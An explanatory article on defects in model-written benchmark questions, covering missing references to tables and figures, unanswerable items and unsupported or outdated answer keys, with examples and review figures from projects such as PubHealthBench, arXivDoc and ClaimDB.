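# Defects in machine-generated benchmark questions: missing references, unanswerable items and unsupported answer keys

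## What is a machine-generated benchmark question, and when is it valid?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with recorded answers that researchers use to measure and compare language models. A machine-generated benchmark question is one that a language model wrote, usually from a document such as a research paper or a page of government guidance. An item is one such question and everything that belongs to it. A multiple-choice item has a stem, which poses the question; a key, which is the answer recorded as correct; and distractors, which are the options that should be wrong. The generator is the model that writes the item, the source passage is the text it works from, and the test-taker is the model or person who answers.

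*Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) represents a multiple-choice question as a stem *q* and a set of choices *C*. One choice, *a*, is the key, and the others are the distractors, *D* = *C* \ {*a*}. Scoring checks whether the test-taker picked *a*. The score is informative only if *a* is the best choice in *C* and the test-taker had the means to find that out. A generator can produce questions that fail either condition.

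### Why models write benchmarks

Researchers have studied automatic question generation for more than two decades (*ActuBench*, 2026). Models that follow written instructions later made it practical to produce complete questions in bulk, including the distractors (wrong answer choices).

The most obvious reason to use machine-generated questions is that they cost little. *YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) describes imitating seven subject sections of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test that students had assembled by hand from online sources. This took a few Wikipedia pages per subject and cost under $15 in total. *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2025) reports about $16 for an average run with the most expensive model used, half for writing the questions and half for testing models on them.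 Runnable software-engineering tasks are harder to build than questions, but *BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia, 2026) reports generating them in 36 minutes each, at 79 cents per task. Bouzenia warns that showing a task runs does not show it is valid, which needs a separate check. The same warning applies to the other two projects, and all three figures cover only computing, not people's time. To check the quality of their questions, Shashidhar and colleagues had twenty trained annotators review 2,000 of them, with three ratings for each.

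Another reason to generate questions by machine is that static tests become less useful over time, as the best models come to score near the maximum and the questions leak into training data. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists both problems alongside cost, and *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026) describes agents that automate the entire construction so that new tests can appear as models improve. YourBench comes with 7,368 documents that all appeared after 1 March 2025, too late for the training data of the models under test. *Healthy LLMs?* (Harris, Grayson and colleagues, 2025) presents PubHealthBench, a model-written test of public health guidance built at the UK Health Security Agency. The government revises that guidance so often that a hand-written test would soon be out of date. Harris, Grayson and colleagues assume that models have already read some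 of the guidance, which is public. The new questions protect against memorized answer keys but not against prior knowledge of the documents, which is reasonable because the test is meant to measure that knowledge.

Models can also write questions about specialist documents that general tests barely cover. For *AstroMLab 1* (2024), Gemini-1.5-Pro wrote five questions on each of 885 astronomy review articles, 4,425 in all. *Automated MCQA Benchmarking at Scale* (Gokdemir, Getty and colleagues, 2025) uses more than 22,000 papers and abstracts on radiation and cancer biology, and *TeleTables* (2026) uses tables from the telecom industry.

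### From document to item

Most pipelines have the same stages, and PubHealthBench is a convenient one to follow because its builders give a count at nearly every step.

They began by converting 1,150 guidance documents to plain text. PDFs don't convert as easily as web pages, so they first extracted each PDF's raw text with an ordinary tool. They then gave that text and a picture of each page to GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model that can read images, which produced a cleaner version.

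Next they cut the text into chunks small enough for a generator to handle one at a time. Harris and colleagues cut at the headings, which gave 20,488 chunks, and copied the higher-level headings into each chunk to show roughly where it belonged in the document. A model removed chunks that contained no public health recommendation, the team removed those longer than about 2,000 words, and 7,946 remained. YourBench cuts by meaning instead. It turns each sentence into a vector and computes the cosine similarity of neighbouring sentences. Once a chunk has passed a minimum length, a new one starts if the similarity falls below a threshold or if the next sentence would take the chunk over a maximum length. The generator also gets a summary of the whole document, because a chunk such as a bare table may make little sense on its own.

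Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, then wrote the questions, using each PubHealthBench chunk along with the chunks on either side. The prompt's instructions were, in order, to list the important points in the passage, list the context that a question would have to include, write a stem, write the key and six distractors, and repeat the process for a second item. The 7,946 chunks could have produced 15,892 items, and the model produced 15,666 in the right format.

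The candidate questions then go through a filter, usually another model. In PubHealthBench, a model checked each candidate for errors, and 14,440 passed. Gokdemir and colleagues had a model score every candidate from 1 to 10 on clarity, accuracy, the plausibility of the distractors and educational value, and discarded anything under 7, which cut 173,318 candidates to 16,680. In *TeleTables*, a validating model sees the question and the table but not the key. It answers four times, and the item passes if at least three of the answers match. Shashidhar and colleagues make the generator quote the words that support its answer, then use approximate string matching to check whether those words occur in the chunk.

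Last, the builders choose which questions to release. Harris and colleagues removed questions about withdrawn guidance, balanced the mix of web pages and PDFs, held back roughly 4,000 items as a possible private test, and published 8,090. Human reviewers later judged about 5.5% of the published questions ambiguous or invalid. "The PubHealthBench questions" could therefore mean 15,666, 14,440 or 8,090 items, depending on the stage. A defect rate, the share of items that fail at least one condition of validity, is hard to interpret without knowing the stage at which it was measured.

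Some generators work without a source passage. Zheng and colleagues gave theirs "domain cards", structured summaries of a field's topics and terms that they extracted from existing benchmarks. The answer key for such a question depends on the generator's prior knowledge, and a reviewer has no text to check it against.

### Tests with the source and tests without it

Whether a question is valid depends on what the test-taker can consult. For *ResearchQA* (Imran and Solanky, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 6,211 questions about 494 papers, to be answered with the relevant paper available. *ResearchQA* gives "What was the sample size?" as an example of a simple lookup question. It is valid in that setting, but without the paper nobody could know which sample it refers to.

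Majurski and Matuszek found the same problem in questions that people had written. One question, "What day was the game played on?", came with a paragraph about Super Bowl 50. They wanted to ask models the question without the paragraph, so they had a model rewrite the question to name the event, the stadium and the city. The answer, 7 February 2016, stayed the same.

Builders who plan to withhold the source therefore use the prompt to ask for questions that stand on their own. Harris and colleagues told their generator that the test-taker would not have the text and that each question had to state the relevant disease, population, place and period. Gokdemir and colleagues forbade any reference to the source, then tested models on the same questions with and without source passages. TinyLlama, a very small model, scored 17.6% unaided, slightly above the 14% expected from guessing among seven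 options, and 43.4% when a search system supplied passages from the papers. Questions used both ways must still make sense without the source.

In a middle case, the test-taker starts without the source but may search for it. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a biology benchmark whose literature questions were created mostly by human experts, has three versions of the task for each figure or table. The test-taker gets the image, the whole paper, or neither. In the third version, the test-taker has to find the paper first, and reviewers checked that the question contained enough information to lead to the right document.

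Reviewers apply different standards too. The YourBench annotators had the source in front of them and marked a question invalid if answering it took any outside knowledge. The PubHealthBench reviewers asked whether the question could stand alone. An item may pass either check and fail the other, so the two projects' percentages of valid items measure different things. *KLEAR* (2026), a model-written Korean benchmark, uses both kinds of check. Its annotators first judge the surface quality of each question without the source material, then see the material and judge the content. Of 1,964 candidates, 287 passed the automatic checks and this review.

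### Four conditions for a valid item

The rules that educators have for writing test items run to long lists, but four conditions cover the defects that matter most here. They are easiest to see on a small example. The following passage is invented:

> A trial gave drug X to 240 adults. Average illness fell from 12 days to 8. Table 2 gives results by age.

An item must be self-contained, meaning that the test-taker can understand it using only the material they have. The question "According to Table 2, which age group recovered fastest?" does not meet this requirement, even if the test-taker is given the passage, because the passage mentions the table but does not include it. A test-taker with the full trial report could easily answer the question.

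It must also be answerable, with an answer determined by the material or knowledge that the test is meant to draw on. "How long did the trial last?" is clear to someone holding the passage, but the passage doesn't give the trial's length. The 12 days and 8 days are lengths of illness, though a generator or test-taker could mistake one of them for the answer. The defect is in the pairing of question and key, so the same question would be answerable if its key were "the passage does not say." ResearchQA includes questions about things the paper never addresses, such as the placebo arm of a study that had only one arm, and the correct response is to point this out and decline to answer.

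The key must be supported, meaning it follows from the source passage. Suppose the stem is "By how many days did average illness fall?" and the key is 6, but the fall is 12 − 8 = 4. If 4 is among the distractors, a test-taker who subtracts correctly loses the point.

Finally, no distractor may be defensible, meaning as good an answer as the key. For example, the question "By how much did average illness fall?" might have "4 days" as the key and "one third" as a distractor. If the average was 12 days before the fall, both answers are right. A reviewer who checks only the key against the passage will find nothing wrong, because both are fine.

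These conditions don't cover faults in the scoring software or whether an item is useful. Stanford AI Lab's blog post *fantastic bugs* gives the example of a grader that accepts "4" and rejects "$4.00", which is a fault in the software and not in the item. A valid item may also be less useful than a human-written one because it is too easy. *SHELF* (2026) cites work by Gill and colleagues, who had models write versions of two reading-comprehension datasets. They found the results valid under the annotation guidelines but easier for models than the human originals.

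Harris and colleagues sorted items into five categories that they adapted from *Are We Done with MMLU?*, an audit of MMLU by Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) that Joshua Harris also worked on. The audit shows that people make these mistakes too. One econometrics item in MMLU opens by referring to "the VAR model of equation 16" but contains no equation 16.

| PubHealthBench category | Nearest error type in the MMLU audit | Condition at stake | Example from the invented passage |
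|---|---|---|---|
| Valid question and options | None | All four hold | "In a trial that gave drug X to 240 adults, by how many days did average illness fall?", key 4 |
| Ambiguous question | Bad question clarity | Self-contained, often answerable too | "According to Table 2, which age group recovered fastest?"; "How long did the trial last?" |
| Ambiguous options | Bad options clarity | Answerable | Options such as "the first group" and "the second group", with nothing to identify them |
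| Incorrect answer | No correct answer; wrong ground truth | Supported key | Fall in days, key 6 |
| Multiple correct answers | Multiple correct answers | No defensible distractor | Key "4 days", distractor "one third" |

The categories do not match exactly, because the audit distinguished items with no correct option from items that have one but whose answer key marks a different option, while PubHealthBench classifies both as "incorrect answer". An answer key can also be correct but unsupported, if the generator took the answer from memory rather than from the passage.

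A reviewer gives each item the first label in the table that applies, so an item with several defects is counted only once. The item with 6 as its key has the wrong key, but its stem also never names the trial, which makes the question unclear to a test-taker without the passage. The reviewer therefore labels it an ambiguous question, and the bad key is not counted. As a result, counts for the later categories are minimums.

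Even experts found the labels hard to apply. Two of them reviewed 150 items from an early version of the pipeline and agreed on 81%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.39. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 69% agreement, so the reviewers did modestly better than chance. A panel with a third expert settled the disagreements. For the later review of 800 finished items, the team switched to three grades: good, acceptable and invalid. They write that it was hard to decide how much context a question can lack and still be valid, and when a challenging distractor becomes a second right answer.

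## Why do generated questions refer to figures, tables and studies that are not there?

A generator writes each question with the source passage in its input, but the test-taker often gets the question alone. Phrases like "the study" or "the second group" are clear next to the passage, as they are between two people looking at the same document, so writers don't normally spell them out. A test-taker without the passage can't tell what the phrases refer to.

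Khalighinejad, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2026), in *Document-as-Image Representations Fall Short for Scientific Retrieval*, encountered this problem while building arXivDoc, a set of 547 model-drafted, human-edited search queries about scientific papers. Each query has to lead a search system to one paper out of 8,210, so it has to make sense without that paper. Many of the first drafts by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did not. One was "Can the top polyhedron be obtained from the cube by a shear?", which is a reasonable question for anyone looking at the figure. ArXivQA, an older model-written set, includes "What does the black sphere with an arrow represent in these diagrams?" That question works when the diagrams come with it, but not as a query for searching a whole library.

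### Where the table goes missing

Most generators work from plain text. Converting a PDF to text usually keeps the sentences and loses the pictures, so a reference to Figure 2 can remain after the figure itself is gone. For *NuclearQAv2*, Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues (2026) converted a nuclear engineering textbook with a tool that recovers prose and equations, and left the images out for simplicity. People wrote some of the benchmark's 1,239 questions, and Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model, wrote others from the converted text. The researchers told the model to write only questions that a reader could answer without the book, and to avoid questions about where something appears in it. If a passage could not yield such questions, the pipeline discarded the model's output. People then removed unclear questions by hand. The paper does not report how many questions were removed at either step.

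Cutting the text into chunks can also separate a table from the sentence that discusses it. The PubHealthBench generator receives neighbouring chunks, which help it identify "this group" when the group was named a page earlier. But the test-taker never sees those chunks, so they help only if the generator copies the group's name into the question.

Exam questions written by people lose their figures in the same way when someone copies the text into a dataset without the pictures. An audit of medical exam questions found an item with a missing figure, and the MMLU item about "equation 16" is similar. A generator that works through thousands of chunks, however, has many more chances to produce this defect.

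### Visible and hidden references

Some missing references are easy to find with a word search for "Table", "Figure", "the passage" and "mentioned above", which takes seconds on a whole benchmark. Someone still has to check the results, because the search also matches phrases like "periodic table" and because a reference may be deliberate. *From Document Silos to Process Intelligence* (2026) describes model-written questions about drug-development reports. One stem names both the report, TR-1-083-#13, and its Table 51, so a test-taker who can open the report can find the table.

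Phrases such as "the authors" and "this region" are less reliable signs of a missing reference. "This region" is fine in a question that has just named the Sahel, so a word search can only find questions to check.

A question can also depend on missing material without containing any word that points to it. An invented example is "How many days should an infected child stay away from school?" The answer depends on the disease, the country and the date of the guidance, which the generator may have seen in the headings above the passage. A word search won't catch the gap, and the test-taker may not notice it either and may answer for chickenpox when the passage was about measles. Symbols cause the same problem. If only one paper defines *f*<sub>spec</sub>, a question about it looks like any other technical question, but only someone who has read that paper can interpret it.

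People also leave necessary details out of questions. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, used a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, to label questions from four human-written sets as fully specified or not, without any accompanying passages. It labeled 15.9% of a sample from TriviaQA and 53.4% of the questions in FRAMES as not fully specified. TriviaQA's figure is probably lower because its quiz questions have to make sense to strangers. The question in the paper's title doesn't specify the championship, the year or the meaning of "richest". The keyed answer is Manchester City, but GPT-4o answered Leicester City.

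These percentages are rough because the labelling model matched expert labels on only 77% of a 150-question test set, and it flagged vague standards such as "best" as well as missing context.

*Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026) reports similar omissions in two sets of questions about images, rating 59% of the questions in E-VQA and 47% of those in InfoSeek as ambiguous. For example, "How big can this plant become?" does not specify height or diameter. The audit attributes the ambiguity mainly to fill-in templates and the automatic conversion of database entries into questions, which drop the qualifiers, so simple programs can evidently produce hidden references without a language model.

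### Telling the generator what to include

The PubHealthBench prompt has rules for both problems. It forbids any mention, in the stem or the options, of parts of the document that the generator did not receive. Its examples are "refer to section 10", a pointer to an appendix, and a condition such as the patient having answered yes to question 1. To prevent hidden references, the question must include everything on the generator's list of necessary context unless it is irrelevant. The prompt also states that the two questions from each passage will be separated, so the second can't depend on the first.

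When Harris and colleagues give a model the multiple-choice test, they tell it that each question concerns UK Health Security Agency guidance available on the government's website on 8 January 2025, so a question that doesn't name the country or the date is still answerable in their test. Anyone who copies the questions without that line reintroduces the defect. The human reviewers of the finished benchmark were also fairly lenient, since they could rate a question "acceptable" even if it lacked some context.

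Medical research has a checklist for context called PICO: the population, the intervention, what it is compared with, and the outcome. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) uses it for SciConBench, a benchmark of 9,214 questions with answers written by medical experts. A model wrote each question from the stated objective of a systematic review, and the question was meant to cover all four elements. Two medical students checked 100 of the questions and found 92% complete on this checklist and 96% clear and answerable. A question may leave out an element and still be answerable, for instance when the comparison is obvious. The checklist is useful because it lists what a reviewer should look for, which a general instruction to "include all context" does not. A field such as astronomy would need a different checklist.

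*QVAC Genesis III* (2026), a project that generates training data, takes a more drastic approach. It tells its generator to ignore the details of the passage, use it only as inspiration for topics, and never refer to a passage, book, figure or table in the questions. This should make the generator much less likely to write "the study", but the answer keys then depend on its own knowledge, as they do when it works from domain cards. That may be tolerable in training data, but a benchmark needs keys that someone can verify.

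### Rewriting a question so that it stands alone

Builders can also let the generator write freely and repair the questions afterwards. Khalighinejad and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rewrite each draft so that a knowledgeable reader could answer it without the paper or its figures. The model had to keep the variables, units and experimental conditions, but remove every mention of figures, tables and panels, along with words such as "this" and "above". It also had to avoid placeholders like "the parameter" unless the field made them clear, and leave undefined symbols unchanged rather than invent meanings for them. If no standalone version was possible, it was to return null (an empty result) with a short reason.

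The polyhedron question became "Can an oblique parallelepiped be obtained from a cube by an affine shear?" The new version preserves the original only if the top shape in the figure is an oblique parallelepiped, and it would read just as smoothly if that guess were wrong.

Often the model changed a few words when it should have returned null. One draft asked what follows about a parameter's rate of change if the variable on the x-axis represents time. The rewrite replaced "the variable on the x-axis" with "the independent variable", but the reader still can't tell which parameter the question is about. In one respect this is worse than no rewrite, because a word search can no longer find the reference to the missing figure.

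The team therefore added a separate validation step, again with GPT-5.2. The validator does not see the paper, and it should pass a question only if all of the following hold:

- The question contains no reference to local context, such as "this figure" or "these results".
- A knowledgeable person could answer it without the paper, so it cannot rest on a symbol or setting that only the paper defines.
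- It asks for the same information as the original question.
- An expert in the field could interpret every name, variable and symbol in it.

The ban on inventing meanings for symbols makes more sense given the second criterion. The rewriter leaves *f*<sub>spec</sub> unchanged, and the validator should then reject the question unless the symbol is standard in the field. But the validator doesn't have the paper, so it can't check where a symbol comes from and has to rely on what it learned in training.

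This step rejected 31% of the queries about text (leaving 525 of 761), 76% of those about figures (leaving 159 of 650) and 89% of those about tables (leaving 280 of 2,648). Questions about tables and figures therefore seem much harder to detach from their source than questions about prose.

The percentages were measured after the queries had been rewritten and filtered, so they are not the rate at which GPT-5.2 writes defective questions. The filter removed roughly 40% of the queries because a simple keyword search already found the right paper. Keyword search works well on queries that name their subject precisely, so the filter probably removed many of the best-specified ones. The generation prompt for text queries also favors vaguer questions, since it includes an instruction to avoid the paper's distinctive terms. Making questions hard to search for therefore conflicts with making them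 self-contained.

Human reviewers then edited or removed queries, leaving 229 about text, 100 about figures and 218 about tables. Even so, one published example asks which subtype of pulsating star shows the strongest link between the size and the period of its variations "across stars spanning a wide range of distances". The quoted phrase sounds like a description of one paper's sample, and a different sample might give a different answer.

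Rewriting underspecified questions can change models' scores substantially. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite the questions flagged as underspecified, and each model answered the other's versions. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the answer key, rose from 34.6% to 51.8%, and Gemini's rose from 41.2% to 50.6%. The only decline was on TriviaQA, where Gemini's score fell from 76.0% to 74.4%. Huang and colleagues treat the gains as an upper bound because the rewriters could see the keys and may have steered the questions towards them. They also checked whether the rewrites repeated words from the keys and found little overlap.

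### The "Table 2" question, step by step

The invented passage about drug X mentions a Table 2 but does not include it. Suppose the generator writes a question about the table, and a builder tries to make that question usable for test-takers who will not have the passage.

| Version of the stem | Word search for "Table" | Validator's four criteria |
|---|---|---|
| "According to Table 2, which age group recovered fastest?" | Finds it | Fails: refers to a table the reader lacks |
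| "Which age group recovered fastest?" | Finds nothing | Fails: names no drug, illness or trial |
| "In a trial that gave drug X to 240 adults, which age group recovered fastest?" | Finds nothing | Fails: the answer is available only in the trial's report |
| "Which age group recovers fastest on drug X?" | Finds nothing | Fails: asks about the drug in general, not about this trial |

The correct result is null. A validator is most likely to wrongly accept the third version, because it names the trial and reads like a finished exam question. But it tests only whether the test-taker has memorized one row of one table. A lenient validator might reason that somebody who knows the trial could answer it, which would be a fair argument if the trial were famous.

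The generator never had the table either, so its answer key could only be a guess. Supplying the table would make the question usable, provided someone also checked the key against it. Otherwise the builder should replace the question with one about something the passage contains, such as the fall in average illness.

### A panel of judges

Some builders discard items that fail a check instead of rewriting them. *ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) is a model-written benchmark of 53,368 statements. The test-taker must say whether a database supports a statement, contradicts it, or lacks the information to decide. GPT-5 wrote the statements from existing questions and their answers, so phrases like "the answer above" can easily slip in. The prompt forbade them and told the model to state any needed context in the statement itself.

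Three smaller models from other companies, Phi-4, Grok 3 mini and Mistral Small, then judged every statement. They checked whether its label was correct and whether it was self-contained, and ran two further checks on statements that the database could not settle. A single objection from any judge was enough to discard a statement. The judges flagged 1.7% as not self-contained and 5.6% as wrongly labelled, and the whole procedure removed about 14%. On a test set of 150 human-labelled statements, the panel caught all four bad ones, but four is too few to show how many it would miss in general.

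The 1.7% also covers less than the word "self-contained" suggests. The judges were told to check only for "meta-references", such as "this question" and "as mentioned earlier", and not for a missing year or place. They also had the original question and answer in their input, which makes missing details easy to overlook. The arXivDoc validator works without the source, which is closer to a test-taker's position. The ClaimDB figure is best read as the rate at which GPT-5 broke an explicit ban on visible references, as counted by a strict panel.

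### Questions about images

When questions are generated from images, the generator itself may lack context. In *VeriSciQA*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined 100 random items from ArXivQA, whose generator worked from figures in scientific papers, and found errors in 37. In 19, the question or answer didn't match the figure. Another 7 had questions based on a misunderstanding of the figure's purpose, 6 didn't need the figure, and 5 required knowledge from elsewhere in the paper.

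One of those five questions is "Which emotion pair is least likely to co-occur?", about a grid of shaded squares. The answer key gives disgust and fear, because their square is the lightest. The test-taker has only the figure, and would need the paper to know whether a light square means a rare combination.

Li and colleagues trace such errors partly to what they call information asymmetry. The paragraphs that discuss a figure define its symbols and say what it is meant to show, but the generator often gets only the figure and perhaps a caption, so it fills in the rest from general knowledge. Because the generator sees too little to determine what the question needs, the test-taker lacks that context too. In text benchmarks, the generator typically has more information than the test-taker but leaves it out of the question.

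VeriSciQA, a model-written dataset, starts from paragraphs that cite a figure. A text model extracts individual claims about the figure and turns them into questions with answers. A vision model that is given the figure adds three wrong options. Every question comes with the figure's caption.

When questions are generated from the paragraphs, the text model is again working from prose that the test-taker will not have. The questions then go through three filters. The first two check that a model can find the answer in the paragraphs and cannot find it from the caption alone. The third addresses the missing prose: a vision model gets the question, options, figure and caption, and the item is kept only if the model picks the key. Of 261,116 generated questions, 55,372 passed the first two filters and 20,272 passed all three.

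The final filter is a more direct test than asking a judge whether a question looks self-contained, because a model has to answer the question as a test-taker would. However, the filter can pass defective questions if the model guesses correctly among four options or fills in missing context from memory, and it will reject sound questions that are too hard for the model.

### Counting the defect by itself

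None of these studies reports how many items in a finished, model-written text benchmark refer to something the test-taker lacks. Li and colleagues' 5 in 100 comes closest to a separate count, but it concerns questions that come with their figure. ClaimDB's 1.7% covers only visible references, in statements the builders later discarded. PubHealthBench's label "ambiguous question" combines missing context with bad grammar and questions about made-up countries. A builder could get a separate count with fairly little effort by giving reviewers a sample of finished questions without the source, asking them to write down what is missing, and then showing them the passage to see whether it supplies the answer.

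## How do questions end up with no answer, or with a key the source does not support?

A question can name its trial, population and date and still have no correct answer on record. Giving the test-taker the source passage fixes a missing reference but does not correct an answer key that the passage fails to support, though a careful reader could then notice the problem.

### Five ways for a key to fail

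Some questions can't be answered from the passage. For example, a quiz on a clinical trial's consent form might include a question about how long people will take part, even though the form doesn't give a duration.

In other items, the passage settles the question but no option states the answer. *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (An, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a university data science course, for which Google's Gemini models wrote quiz questions from the lecture notes. The question is what remains of a three-by-three array after a Python command keeps the last three rows and drops the last column. The array holds the numbers 1 to 9 and all three rows stay, so the correct answer is the rows (1, 2), (4, 5) and (7, 8). Three of the four options have only two rows, and the fourth has the right rows in reverse order.

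A key can also contradict the passage, for instance by giving a dose of 10 mg where the passage gives 5 mg. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, distinguishes such contradictions from unsupported additions, where an answer makes a claim that the text does not back up. *Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge* (2025) illustrates an addition with a question about what someone needs in order to study in a certain country. The reference material lists documents A and B, but the answer adds a plausible document C, which may or may not be a real requirement.

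Finally, a correct key can become outdated. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, point to SelfAware, a 2023 benchmark whose key gives China as the world's most populous country, though India now has more people.

These cases overlap. Every item needs a key, so a generator that asks a question the passage doesn't settle has to take the key from outside the passage, and that key is also an unsupported addition. The difference matters mainly for repair, because deleting document C fixes the list, but removing the key to an unsettled question leaves no supported answer.

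### When a true key still breaks the test

Whether the passage must support a key depends on what the test measures. Suppose the invented passage about drug X never names the drug's maker, but a generator writes a question about which company makes it and takes the correct answer from its training data.

This item is broken as part of a reading test. A test-taker who reads the passage carefully can't find the answer and has to guess or say that the passage doesn't give one, while someone who already knows the company can get the point without reading it. The score then reflects prior knowledge, which a reading test is supposed to exclude.

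The same item may be fine in a knowledge test, where nobody gets the passage. The passage served only to suggest a topic, and the key only has to be true, so the builder has to check it against another source.

Researchers who grade models' answers make the same distinction. *Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge* notes that an answer can be correct in general but unfaithful to the supplied references. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in models that grade other models, tells its judges to treat a clear contradiction of the context as a fault in any task. It tells them to treat outside knowledge as a fault only when the task implies that the answer must come from the text, as in a summary.

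An outdated key has the opposite problem, since the source supports it but it is no longer correct. If the source is a passage from 2019, the item still works as a reading test in 2026, but not as a test of current knowledge.

Jiang and colleagues measured how often keys become outdated in five older question sets, none of them written by models. They picked out the questions whose answers change over time, automatically searched the web for the current answers, and compared these with the keys. By July 2025, the share of such questions with an outdated key ranged from 24% in Natural Questions to 64% in BoolQ. These percentages do not apply to the whole benchmarks, mainly because they exclude questions with stable answers. They are also somewhat uncertain, since human reviewers judged only about 90% of the retrieved answers correct.

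BoolQ pairs each yes/no question with a passage. Without the passages, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct matched current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than it matched the old answer keys. With the passages, it matched the old keys more often, by 12.2 points. Jiang and colleagues see the passages as pulling the model toward obsolete answers. That is a fair complaint if BoolQ is supposed to test factual knowledge, but in a reading test the model should answer from the passage.

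| Fault | Reading test, with the passage | Knowledge test, without it |
|---|---|---|
| The passage does not settle the question | Broken, unless the key is "the passage does not say" | Usable if the answer is known elsewhere and the key is true |
| No option states the answer | Broken | Broken |
| The key contradicts the passage | Broken | Broken, unless the passage itself is wrong |
| The key adds something to the passage | Broken | Usable if the addition is true |
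| The key is outdated | Usable if the passage supports it | Broken, unless the question specifies the date |

A builder can keep a knowledge test's answer keys correct when guidance later changes by tying the test to a fixed date, as Harris and colleagues do in their instructions for PubHealthBench. After such a change, though, the test is less useful for checking whether a model is up to date.

### Quotas and thin passages

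Many questions with no answer or an unsupported key start with a request for a fixed number of questions. In *The use of large language models to enhance cancer clinical trial educational materials*, Gao, Varshney and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write quizzes that would let patients check their understanding of a trial. From each of 91 cancer trial consent forms, GPT-4 had to write one multiple-choice question on each of 15 topics taken from US federal rules on informed consent, including the trial's purpose, risks, length and costs. For each topic, it also received a sample question that an oncologist had written about a different trial. It produced 1,335 usable questions out of a possible 1,365.

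GPT-4 got the same 15 topics for every form, whether or not the form covered them. If a form did not mention alternatives to the trial, GPT-4 still had to write a question about them.

To check the items, Gao and colleagues recruited 504 readers through a medical annotation platform. About five readers answered each question with the consent form in front of them. Their most common answer matched the key for 1,307 items (97.9%), and every reader chose the key for more than half of the items.

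The 97.9% match rate is fairly weak evidence that the keys are correct, because the key only has to be the most common answer, not the majority answer. With five readers, two votes are enough if the other three readers each choose a different answer. The team looked closely at 78 items where at least 60% of readers rejected the key and no answer won more than half of the votes. Only 28 items in the whole set counted as mismatches, so at least 50 of these 78 counted as matches.

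Readers' mistakes accounted for 27 of the 78 items, the largest group at about a third. In these, the key was right and the form contained the answer, although in three cases it was buried in a long list of procedures or risks. In another 18 items, the form lacked the information. GPT-4 had made an error in 17 more, giving a wrong key in seven and more than one correct option in ten. Another 13 depended on an ambiguous term. For example, one form told patients to report injuries to their "physician", which could mean either the trial's lead investigator or the patient's own doctor. The last three came from forms that were not in English.

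Thirty-five items, or 2.6% of the full set, had missing information or a generator error. The true figure is probably higher, because nobody reviewed the other items in the same way and the selection rule excluded items on which most readers agreed on an answer other than the key. If four out of five readers pick B and the key is A, a wrong key is one of the most likely explanations, but the item would not have been among the 78 reviewed.

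Gao and colleagues also had GPT-4 summarize consent forms, and the invented material again tended to concern topics the form did not describe. They suggest that training models to be helpful leads them to follow the instruction even when the facts are missing.

A quota can cause the same problem within a single document. In *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025), GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3-8B each wrote roughly 150 to 250 questions from a 45-page document. In a manual review of 75 questions per model, most of the faulty ones came from a few chunks that were too short or had little worth asking about. Models can also pad a set by repeating questions. *Savaal* (2025), which describes a system for generating study questions, reports that GPT-4o often produced duplicates when it wrote questions in batches of 20, despite an instruction not to.

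An and colleagues asked for at least 15 questions for every 10 to 15 minutes of lecture, because they needed five good ones and found that about two thirds were not good enough. The two-thirds figure is an estimate from experience, and it covers many faults besides bad answer keys. Their list of 12 faults includes trivial questions, questions that contain a hint, and distractors that nobody would choose.

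### Writing the question before the answer

A generator that writes both the question and the key can at least choose a question it can answer. In some pipelines, one model writes the question and another has to find an answer to it.

Leite, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues (2025), in *From Model to Classroom*, tested both approaches on reading questions for Portuguese primary schools. They gathered four sets of multiple-choice questions about 12 stories. The first set was written by people and came from an online learning platform owned by the publisher Porto Editora. GPT-4o wrote the second set, and Gemma-2-27B, an open-weight model from Google, wrote the third. Both models produced each whole item in one step. For the fourth set, a small model that the team had trained on questions about fairy tales wrote the stems, and Gemma-2 then wrote the keys and distractors.

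Eighteen people, some of them teachers and the others working with Porto Editora, reviewed 45 items from each set without knowing where an item came from. Three reviewers judged each item, and the majority view counted. They saw the options without the key marked and had to say whether the story contained the answer and, if so, which option, if any, matched it. This tests the key better than asking "Is this key correct?", because the reviewers had to find the answer themselves.

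| Outcome | Human-written | GPT-4o | Gemma-2 | Two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable, with the right key | 33 | 33 | 33 | 25 |
| No correct answer in the story | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Answer in the story but missing from the options | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Multiple valid answers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Mismatched key | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| More than one of these problems | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Rejected earlier for an unclear question or options | 5 | 7 | 10 | 8 |
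| Total | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

The human-written items did no better overall than those from GPT-4o or Gemma-2, and they had the most cases in which the answer was missing from the options. Some of those items may have had a loosely worded key rather than a missing one, since one reviewer commented that the correct option was "not completely in line" with the text. With 45 items per set, differences of one or two mean little.

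The two-step items were clearly worse, and all the items with a mismatched key came from that set. Leite and colleagues attribute this to the division of labour. The five questions with no answer in the story fit that explanation, because Gemma-2 had to supply keys for questions it might not have asked. But the model that wrote the stems was also far smaller than Gemma-2, with 740 million parameters rather than 27 billion. Having Gemma-2 write the stems and the keys in separate steps would show which factor matters more.

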